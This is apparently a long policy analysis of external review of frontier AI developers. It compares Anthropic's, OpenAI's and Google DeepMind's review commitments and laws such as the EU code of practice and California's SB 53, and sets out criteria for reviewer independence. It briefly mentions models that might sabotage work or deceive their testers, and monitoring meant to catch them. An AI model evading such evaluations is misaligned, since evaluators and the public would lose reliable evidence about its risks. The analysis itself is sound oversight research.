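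The reviewer must judge the report's information, reasoning and key claims, and recommend ways to reduce the risks further. The reviewer also assesses how extensive the redactions are, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them are convincing, and whether they fairly balance the company's interests and the public's.

Another question is whether any redacted passage bears on the reviewer's disagreements with the report. Anthropic calls this materiality. Suppose a reviewer thinks the risk of sabotage is higher than Anthropic claims, mainly because of an incident that Anthropic has redacted. The reviewer can't describe the incident, but can tell readers that a redacted passage is part of the reason for the disagreement. Readers then know that the redacted evidence counts against Anthropic's conclusion.

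The list doesn't include whether Anthropic was right to release its models. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to answer the reviewer or follow any of the recommendations. A damning review would hurt the company only if its employees, its customers, the press or governments reacted to it.

Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's size or architecture, but section 3.6 lets them publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review. A voluntary review can give reviewers less freedom. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, but it had more control over that review than it would have over one that its policy required.

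The yearly outside check on Anthropic's compliance covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could show that a report reached its reviewer on the ninth day instead of the seventh, but it probably wouldn't reveal that Anthropic had wrongly concluded that a model isn't highly capable. Anthropic's policy doesn't commit it to publishing the results.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

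OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no equivalent of the two conditions. Under Version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible" to test a model's capabilities "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing". A similar clause covers stress-testing, in which outsiders try to break a model's safeguards, if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and high-quality testing is available. OpenAI says it may seek stress-testing in particular for models above the High threshold.

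These clauses give OpenAI several ways to decline outside testing. Suppose it plans to release a model in ten days. A manager could decide that the internal results are so clear that deeper testing is unnecessary. If the manager does want more tests, the best laboratory may be busy for a month, and OpenAI could decide that nobody suitable is available. If the laboratory is free but needs three weeks, OpenAI could decide that waiting isn't feasible. OpenAI might make all three decisions in good faith, and none would break the framework.

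OpenAI brought in outside reviewers, including SecureBio, before it released Astra. But SecureBio got less time with the model than agreed, and OpenAI's framework set no minimum time that SecureBio could insist on.

The clauses also concern tests, and an outside tester doesn't necessarily see the company's case for release. The provision closest to a review of OpenAI's reasoning lets the Safety Advisory Group ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence before it. The group never has to ask, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish what the experts write.

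Google DeepMind has at least as much discretion. Under version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, the company may engage outside parties, including governments, "where appropriate". This wording lets the company decide whether and when to involve them, so a reader can't infer that any outsider will see the evidence on a particular Gemini model.

The difference in wording affects whether anyone could catch a company breaking its promise. Anthropic would clearly violate section 3.6 if it published a heavily redacted report on a model it had declared highly capable and then didn't commission a review. It would be hard to show that OpenAI had violated its clause, because the company could reply that it had not deemed outside testing warranted.

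### What laws and public pledges require

Laws can require a developer to bring in an outside reviewer, but most of those that apply to frontier models so far leave the decision partly to the developer.

| | Who it covers | What it requires of outsiders' involvement | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the code of practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" | Independent tests of the model, with two exemptions | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
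| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Disclosure of how outsiders took part | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Mainly disclosure | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | An external auditor | Signed September 29, 2026 | None |

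The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. That requirement is in the safety and security chapter of the code of practice, a document companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Companies can be fined for breaking the Act, but departing from the code isn't in itself grounds for a fine.

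Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves, unless an exemption applies. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. This spares a company from hiring testers for every small update, but the company makes the comparison itself. A developer can also go ahead without outside tests if it has searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing tests as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

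A developer that uses no independent evaluator must justify this in its report to the EU's AI Office. A regulator that can impose fines can therefore question that justification, whereas OpenAI only has to satisfy itself that outside testing was unavailable. Separately, the European Commission can order its own tests. The code's weakness is that an outside evaluator has to test the model but doesn't have to examine the developer's whole argument, as a reviewer under Anthropic's policy would. An evaluator could test thoroughly for biological weapons capabilities without learning that the company had misread its cybersecurity test results.

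California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures meant to reduce them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much they involved outside evaluators. A developer could probably comply by reporting that it used none. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

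SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so in principle the state could fine a company that promised an outside review there and then skipped it. But a company can make that promise in a different document from the one it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose, as GovAI noted, and its Responsible Scaling Policy describes itself as voluntary. It therefore isn't clear that California could enforce section 3.6 of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

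New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach, with higher penalties for repeat offences. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's starting date as January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is more demanding because it provides for annual audits from 2028. These audits happen whether or not a particular model is considered dangerous enough to need one, though the developer can still dispute what the auditor should see.

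Two other California bills from 2025 focused on auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified companies would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405, as introduced, would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Such bills could increase the supply of trustworthy reviewers, but they don't require frontier developers to use them.

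The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic gave a small number of congressional offices its own draft, which leaked in September 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes that draft as a modified FRONTIER Act, tougher on some points and more lenient on others. The draft's most important power would let the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described this power in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

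Under the draft, an outside evaluator's finding could help stop a release, a consequence it lacks under the company frameworks. The government would decide when to go to court. Critics, including Nathan Calvin, objected that the draft set an enormously high bar for blocking a model and would override important parts of state law. Cimino replied that Anthropic would revise the text to make clearer that states keep an important role, including in setting standards for independent evaluators. The draft would bind developers only if Congress passed it.

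The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took effect faster because it is only a pledge. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A signatory that doesn't appoint an auditor may be embarrassed, but it won't be fined.

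The Accord may still influence what companies do. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* presented Anthropic's decision to give METR access to its models as fulfilling both the Accord and an earlier commitment by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Anthropic had announced its own commitment about two weeks before the signing, so it might have given METR access without the Accord.

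### Should the developer decide when review begins?

An obvious objection to the company frameworks is that the developer decides whether it will be reviewed. In its analysis of version 3.0, GovAI complained that Anthropic's review requirement applied only under narrow conditions and that, for the time being, the company would be "grading its own homework". The Trust's new power to request a review partly addresses this, since the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and don't need the executives' permission. But they hadn't requested one by August, and the policy doesn't specify when they should.

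A company's incentives can make its judgement about its own models unreliable. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for abandoning the old version of its policy. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Companies have a similar incentive not to declare that an outside review is required, since they could be paying for public criticism of their own work. This incentive is weaker, because a review costs far less than a pause.

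Anthropic has also moved the threshold, revising its definition of automated research in April and again in July 2026. It gave reasons for both changes, and the concept is difficult to define, but each revision changed the point at which an outside review could become compulsory. thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls below the threshold. Anthropic's declaration in November fits the second, more generous prediction, since it announced that it had met the threshold without waiting for proof from its current models.

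Anthropic's main defence is that qualified reviewers are scarce. It writes in its policy that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this kind of review. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he was excited about the move towards external review, so the narrow requirement needn't reflect hostility to the idea. A company that promised a review of every report might have to choose between breaking the promise and hiring an incompetent reviewer. Hiring an incompetent reviewer could be worse than having no review, because the reviewer's approval would falsely reassure people.

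Reviewers are scarce. METR's October review had three authors, who described it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the risk report. If every large developer needed a thorough review several times a year, a few specialists would have to do nearly all of them, leaving less time for tests and research. Four thorough reviews a year might be better than twenty hurried ones.

The shortage of outside reviewers depends partly on whether developers commit to hiring them. Few people will set up an organisation to review risk reports if its only potential customers can decide each time that they don't need it. GovAI argues that a commitment to work with such organisations would credibly signal demand. The supply also seems to be growing. Punto Informatico reported that by October Anthropic was working with METR and was in contact with Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face about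 other evaluations. Not all of these organisations could review a 186-page argument about sabotage, but developers have less reason than they did in February to say that no reviewers are available.

A fixed schedule for outside reviews would make the decision harder to manipulate, but reviewers would sometimes examine the wrong models. An annual audit could come ten months after the release that most needed scrutiny and cover models that nobody uses any more. Basing reviews on danger puts scarce experts where they are most useful, provided that somebody other than the developer can trigger a review.

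The European code suggests a better way to deal with a scarcity of evaluators. It treats outside testing as the norm, and a developer that goes without it must show that it looked for an evaluator and failed to find one. Anthropic could likewise promise an outside review of every risk report and, when it can't arrange one, publish which organisations it approached, how much time and access it offered them, and why they declined.

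## What signs of independence do reviewers look for?

To judge an outside review that they usually can't watch, readers can check four things: the reviewer's ties to the company, who decided what the review would cover, what the reviewer could see, and how freely the reviewer could report it. A failure on any one of these can spoil an otherwise sound review. For example, a professor who has a copy of the model, full freedom to publish and no ties to the company will learn nothing about biological weapons risks if the company asks only about phishing emails.

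*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines "independent" more broadly than people often do when they use it to mean that the developer didn't pay. Evaluators are independent if they can use their own judgement about methods and results, and can publish what they find without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers, data and access to the model. They must also be able to run the tests, repeat them, and keep going when the next model comes out. By this definition, a university team that takes no money from OpenAI but relies on free OpenAI credits isn't fully independent, because OpenAI could decline to renew the credits.

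Some outside assessments don't need to be independent. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method, or supply expertise. A company that only wants to know whether its virology questions are good can hire a virologist who owns its shares, but independence matters when the company wants other people to believe the answer.

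### Ties

A tie is anything that gives the reviewer something to gain or lose from a particular finding. Shares and fees are the obvious examples, but a marriage, a consulting contract or the hope of a job can be ties too.

In section 3.6.1 of its policy, Anthropic bars a reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in the company. The same rule applies to the people who conduct the review and to everyone above them in their organisation. None of these people may have a relative, romantic partner or housemate at Anthropic. Including senior staff is sensible, because a director with Anthropic shares could soften a report that others wrote.

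AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The forum is a network of evaluation organisations, and it promised a new standard in its launch notice, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recommend AEF-1's rule that people must step aside if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in the company under evaluation.

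The two rules exclude different people. If a reviewer's wife left Anthropic last year and kept her shares, AEF-1 requires the reviewer to step aside. Because she no longer works there, Anthropic's policy excludes the reviewer only if her shares count as the reviewer's own financial interest. Anthropic's policy also excludes a reviewer who shares a flat with an Anthropic engineer, but the AEF-1 rule on shares doesn't.

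Section 3.6.1 also sets no waiting period for people who move between Anthropic and a reviewer. An engineer could sell her Anthropic shares on Friday, join a reviewer on Monday, and examine decisions she had helped make. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for cooling-off periods in both directions. These would also reduce the temptation for a reviewer who hopes to work at Anthropic next year to go easy on the company.

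Other business between a reviewer and the company it evaluates is harder to judge. Kalkar and colleagues think reviewers should not sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, just as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting company Accenture would be hard to reconcile with that principle, because Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is due to evaluate Claude. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. Faculty's staff may be scrupulous, but if their report is mild, readers will have no easy way to tell whether that is because the model is safe or because the partnership is valuable to Accenture.

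Small ties to a model provider can also lower a project's independence rating. Masakhane, an African research community, built a benchmark called Uhura and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. Adan and colleagues rate the project's independence as only partial, though they don't claim that these ties changed the results.

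The criteria conflict most over how much of a reviewer's income may come from AI companies. Anthropic's policy rules out teams that "depend entirely" on it "and similar companies" for their income, standing and survival. Read literally, this would allow a firm that earns 95% of its income from AI developers. The four requirements that Anthropic set out for embedded evaluators in October 2026 are worded more strictly. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, evaluators must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

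A limit on the share of income from any one client would be more precise, but a reviewer could meet it and still depend on the industry. Suppose a reviewer earns $1 million a year each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and another $1 million from a foundation. Each client provides only 20% of its income, but a reputation for harsh reports could cost it the 80% that comes from AI companies. Anthropic's phrase "and similar companies" handles this problem better. A small share of income can also matter when the reviewer is very large. A billion-dollar partnership may be a small part of Accenture's business, but Accenture's executives would still notice if a report endangered the partnership.

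Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence. Kalkar and colleagues would have companies pay into a common fund, from which a separate administrator would choose and pay the reviewers. Tom's Hardware reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations and public money. If METR were paid from such a fund, it would be accepting the companies' money for the first time, but it would probably lose little independence, because no company could punish it by withdrawing its contribution.

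### Control of the question

A developer that chooses the reviewer, the scope of the review, the tests and the scoring rules can get a favourable result even from an honest reviewer.

The choice of reviewer matters because it affects how likely a cleared model is to be dangerous. Suppose one in five new models is dangerous in a way its developer denies. A competent reviewer clears 95% of the safe models and mistakenly clears 20% of the dangerous ones. Out of 100 models, the reviewer clears 76 safe ones and 4 dangerous ones, so a cleared model has a 5% chance of being dangerous.

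Now suppose the developer can hire up to three such reviewers and publish only the first favourable report. If the reviewers make mistakes independently, at least one of them will clear a dangerous model 49% of the time (1 − 0.8^3). Nearly every safe model will also be cleared. Out of 100 models, about 80 safe ones and 10 dangerous ones now have a favourable report, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous more than doubles, to 11%, even though every report is honest.

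Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks took securities to another rating agency if the first refused them the top grade, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop AI companies from shopping for reviewers in the same way. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A reader should at least ask whether the company also hired reviewers whose reports were never published.

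It also matters who controls the tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them or choose the ones the model does well on. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private for this reason. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones the company selected.

Kalkar and colleagues would have the reviewer write a plan before testing starts, naming the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. The reviewer could still investigate unexpected results but would have to record each change to the plan and report those results separately. If a company asked halfway through to drop the tests on automated hacking, there would be a record of the request.

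An evaluator can write test questions without controlling the test. In 2025, Singapore and the United Kingdom led an exercise in which government institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found that the exercise's lead ran Kenya's tasks and that the scoring used the lead's tools.

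The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice that the software had scored a Kiswahili answer wrongly had little say over how it worked. Adan and colleagues caution that the records don't show whether the division of work caused the errors or whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Canada, a much richer country, also had no documented part in running the models.

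### Access

Access means the reviewer can get the evidence needed to answer the question. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, that may include a version of the model without safeguards, the company's test logs, conversations with staff, enough computing power, and time to investigate odd results.

Access to a version of the model without safeguards matters because a refusal reveals little about what the model can do. If a tester asks the public version how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the model may lack the information, or it may have been trained not to give it. An evaluator with only a public account can't tell which, but a thief who stole the model and removed its refusal training could.

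AEF-1 sets a fairly low minimum for this kind of access. Evaluators must be able to send the model any questions they like, and ideally they can also examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and rerun tests, and enough time to be thorough. The time requirement is easy to break; SecureBio, for example, got only four business days with Astra.

Brundage and colleagues ask for more, including information about training, governance records, and how a company divides its computing power among projects. Knowing how that power is divided could help an auditor notice a large training run that nobody had mentioned.

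Staff can also explain what the documents omit. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR proposed on October 14, 2026, that developers allow private interviews with employees. An engineer who thinks the company stopped a test too early is more likely to say so without a manager in the room.

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used an algorithmic system and relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about it. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to give credible, complete and timely answers, even though the auditor had legal authority over the agency. This hampered later audits. Kalkar and colleagues give this as a reason to make developers share information directly with evaluators.

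### Freedom to report

Freedom to report means the reviewer can publish an unwelcome conclusion, explain the reasons for it, and say what the review couldn't check. If the developer can block a report, the published ones become harder to interpret. If ten reviewers each examine a different model and only six reports come out, all favourable, the other four may be late, or developers may have blocked them because the findings were alarming.

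Redactions can do as much damage as a veto. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a restriction becomes a problem when the confidential information, such as how the company trained the model, is the reason for the reviewer's concern.

SecureBio's rules do not allow developers to redact results to hide a model's performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and information that could help someone build a weapon, and it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. The rules bind SecureBio but not developers, who can choose another tester if they find the rules too strict.

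METR's October proposals also cover reporting. It wants developers to allow timely publication and to be open about limits on access and about redactions.

Developers have a legitimate interest in correcting mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would give them a structured chance to do so without letting them influence the conclusions. For example, a company should be able to correct a draft that says the model had three attempts at a task when it had ten, but not insist on changing "dangerous" to "notable".

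Reviewers also need to be able to report that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could say this without having to show that the conclusion was false. A reviewer who could only approve or reject the report could not have made that distinction.

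### Where the criteria agree and conflict

The criteria come from a developer, evaluators and researchers, and they overlap considerably. Under all of them, money can threaten a reviewer's independence, and reviewers should see more than the company's public statements.

| | Ties | Control of the question | Access | Freedom to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, section 3.6 (July 2026) | No financial interest or close personal relationships; income must not depend entirely on AI companies | Anthropic selects the reviewer and the Trust approves; the policy lists the topics | The risk report, with only legally necessary redactions, and some answers to questions | Anything except confidential information |
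| Anthropic's four requirements (October 2026), as Clubic reports them | No shares, and no financial or operational dependence | Anthropic chooses evaluators with specialist expertise | Reaches training and safeguards | Freedom to publish |
| Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) | Disclosure of financial relationships; cooling-off periods | Standard terms; auditors set their own measures | Deep access, in proportion to the confidence sought | Company may correct facts; public version may have redactions |
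| AEF-1 (December 2025) | No direct shares for evaluators or their immediate family | Evaluator decides scope and methods | Open-ended questions at a minimum; enough time and computing power | Evaluator decides how to present results |
| Adan and colleagues (November 2026) | No undue influence from developers or suppliers of infrastructure | Evaluator chooses what to test and how | Evaluator can run and repeat tests across model releases | No restrictions on publication |
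| Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026) | As AEF-1, and no consulting for the companies reviewed | A fund administrator assigns the reviewer | Reviewer states what it needs; an arbitrator settles disputes | Full report for the company and an oversight body; a shorter public statement |

AEF-1 sets conditions for a particular evaluation, while Adan and colleagues also ask whether the evaluator could repeat it the next year. A team with generous access for six weeks could meet every condition of AEF-1 and still be unable to check the next model. In the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, teams that designed their tests but didn't control their computers, funding or model access had at most partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions.

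The criteria also differ on how much the public should learn, and the proposal with the strictest financial separation isn't the most open. Kalkar and colleagues' plan would give the public a formal statement of what the reviewer examined, the overall result and its limits. Under section 3.6, Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish its findings and its disagreements with the company. Readers who want to follow the argument might learn more from Anthropic's arrangement, even though Anthropic picks the reviewer.

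Many of the people who write these criteria would benefit from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI systems, and Kalkar and all three co-authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. Their recommendations may still be right, but evaluators have reasons to favour more evaluation, just as developers have reasons to favour less.

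States have begun to judge independence themselves. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which lets organisations seek an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. The law doesn't require developers to use designated organisations. In Illinois, the auditors who will examine large developers from 2028 must be competent and financially independent of those companies. Someone will have to decide how the financial requirement applies to a firm with four AI clients.

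### Distance against access

Reviewers with the fewest ties to a developer often see the least, because developers give their most sensitive material to people they have come to trust by working with them. Expertise also tends to come with ties, since someone who understands how a model might deceive its testers has probably worked at a frontier company or alongside people who have. Kalkar and colleagues note that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and contractors, and that the two groups often have the same social networks and similar ideas about which risks matter. Anthropic's demand for experienced reviewers therefore makes its rule on personal relationships harder to follow.

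Access can also tie an evaluator to a company. An evaluator that has spent months negotiating for on-site access knows that it could lose that access if it publishes a hostile report, even without a threat from the company. Adan and colleagues write that researchers who depend on the industry's infrastructure face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their future access.

Anthropic defends embedded evaluators by comparing them to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside the bank. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedding will make it normal for evaluators to work on the developers' terms. That fear is reasonable, but evaluators who stayed outside would see less evidence, and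 the companies would still decide who saw the rest.

Brundage and colleagues deal with the trade-off by proposing four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly report on a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company, including its security and decisions. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

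The paper recommends level 1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general. Level 2 is its near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and it uses more confidential information and relies less on the companies' own statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Every outside review today therefore depends partly on the developer's honesty, however much access the reviewer has.

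The levels are useful because they make a reviewer state how much it took on trust. "An independent auditor found the model safe" could describe a week of tests on a public product or six months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse when those assumptions fail. If an auditor approves a model on the assumption that only employees can use it, the approval should lapse when the company opens the model to customers.

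The trade-off between independence and access would be weaker if developers couldn't withdraw access at will. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies could show their most sensitive material to a few auditors on site, under strict confidentiality agreements. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body check the reviewers' security and that an arbitrator decide whether the company must hand over a disputed document. A reviewer could then be both independent and well informed, but developers are unlikely to accept a binding arbitrator unless a law requires it.

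### Two reports on one model

A hypothetical developer claims that its new model can't give meaningful help with attacks on power grids, and that the public version answers fewer than 1% of dangerous requests.

The developer pays a contractor $500,000 to review the first claim. The contractor gets six weeks, a version of the model without safeguards, the company's test logs and interviews with staff. But the developer writes the 60 test tasks, and the report needs the developer's approval. The model completes 9 tasks, below the developer's threshold of 30, and the contractor reports that the claim holds.

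An academic with no connection to the developer opens an ordinary account and spends $3,000 of her own money. She writes 1,000 dangerous requests, and the model gives useful answers to 30 of them, or 3%. She publishes this the next day. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between her figure and the developer's.

The contractor has very good access but does badly on ties, control of the question and freedom to report. The academic's access is about as poor as possible, but she does well on everything else. She may be motivated to find something alarming, since it will get her more attention than a dull result, but she has published her requests and anyone with an account can repeat them.

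| Claim | Contractor's report | Academic's report |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model completes 15% of the company's tasks | Supports it well | Can't test it |
| The model can't help with attacks on power grids | Supports it only if the company's tasks resemble real attacks | Can't support it, but one working attack plan would refute it |
| The public version answers fewer than 1% of dangerous requests | Didn't test it | Strong evidence against it, for requests like hers |
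| The company disclosed all of its relevant tests | The contractor may know, but readers can't rely on a report that the company approved | Can't test it |
| The company quickly blocks people who make dangerous requests | Could check the logs, but the company didn't ask | Evidence against it, if her account stayed open throughout |

Readers should also consider which result each reviewer might favor. The contractor's client had paid it half a million dollars and could have blocked the report. If the contractor had reported that the model completed 40 tasks, readers could have taken the result very seriously, because it would have disappointed the client. They have more reason to doubt a reassuring result from the same contractor.

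The developer may reply that the academic's requests were harder than its own, and that both percentages are correct. The academic can't settle this because she hasn't seen the developer's requests. The contractor could settle it in an afternoon by running both sets on the public version, if the developer agreed to allow the test and publish the result.

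## Does it matter who picks and pays the reviewer?

It matters a good deal when reviewers earn their living from the companies they review. The best evidence comes from factories in India, where auditors became more honest after researchers changed how they were assigned and paid. Studies of drug trials suggest the same. AI is harder to judge because some of the best-known evaluators take no money from developers but still need developers to give them access.

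### An experiment with factory auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors check how much industrial plants pollute. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal emissions risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a different system, covering 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 plants joined the new system and the rest kept the old one.

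Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution and leave a modest profit. An independent agency then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were breaking the limit. The plants also began to pollute less.

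Duflo and colleagues chose at random which plants joined the new system, so the honest auditors are unlikely to have simply had cleaner clients. But the experiment changed several things at once. The auditors may have become honest because the plants no longer chose them, because the plants no longer paid them, or because someone might repeat their measurements. Anyone who copies only one of these changes may not get the same result.

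AI developers usually choose their reviewers, as the plants in Gujarat did. Developers will also commission the audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026), so the state may recreate part of Gujarat's old system. The auditors must be financially independent, but an audit firm that wants next year's contract will still have a reason to be lenient.

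The comparison is also weaker because an AI reviewer often judges an argument, such as a company's claim that its monitoring would catch a model that was sabotaging its work, and honest experts can disagree about that. A second technician can expose an invented pollution reading by repeating the measurement, but it is harder to show that an AI reviewer was too lenient.

Gujarat's auditors also measured emissions against a legal limit, whereas developers write most AI capability thresholds themselves. The plants probably cleaned up partly because the state could punish them. A developer that gets a bad review under its own voluntary policy faces mainly embarrassment, so making reviews more honest might change its behaviour less than it did the plants'.

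### What drug trials add

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 manufacturers' studies would.

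The conclusions of the manufacturers' studies also matched their results less often, with a ratio of 0.83. That figure comes from only six papers, and its confidence interval is 0.70 to 0.98, so the true difference could be very small. Still, it is a good reason to read an AI review's results before its summary.

Companies may sponsor trials of products they already have good reason to think will work, which would explain part of the gap without any bias. But Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard assessments of a study's methods could not explain the gap. A trial can follow all the usual rules and still favour its sponsor, for example because the company chose a weak rival drug for the comparison. Similarly, a developer can give an honest tester a set of tasks that its model happens to be bad at.

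In one respect, the incentives are worse in AI than in drug testing. A drug company wants to show that its product works, so it has a reason to avoid careless trials, which may miss a real benefit. An AI developer testing for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find none. If the tester writes poor prompts or runs out of time, the model looks safer, and nobody at the company has a commercial reason to complain.

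### Who funds the evaluators

METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. But developers give it what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for by the amount of text. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office.

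METR doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. This prevents a developer's staff from funding their own examiner. The stated rule doesn't mention investors or former executives. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. METR has worked with Google DeepMind on a pilot risk assessment. Schmidt Sciences' donation doesn't give Google any control over METR, and METR has enough other donors that it could probably manage without it. METR says independent funding helps keep its research accurate, and that it discloses conflicts of interest it can't remove.

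METR's personal ties to AI companies may be harder to avoid than its financial ones. NPR found a disclosure that METR worked from a research centre that some AI company staff also used, and that people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs such ties against the skills it needs.

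Accenture has much stronger financial ties. Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's work as an embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group in December, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. If the evaluators found Claude unsafe for business use, Accenture would have to explain this to clients it had just helped to install Claude.

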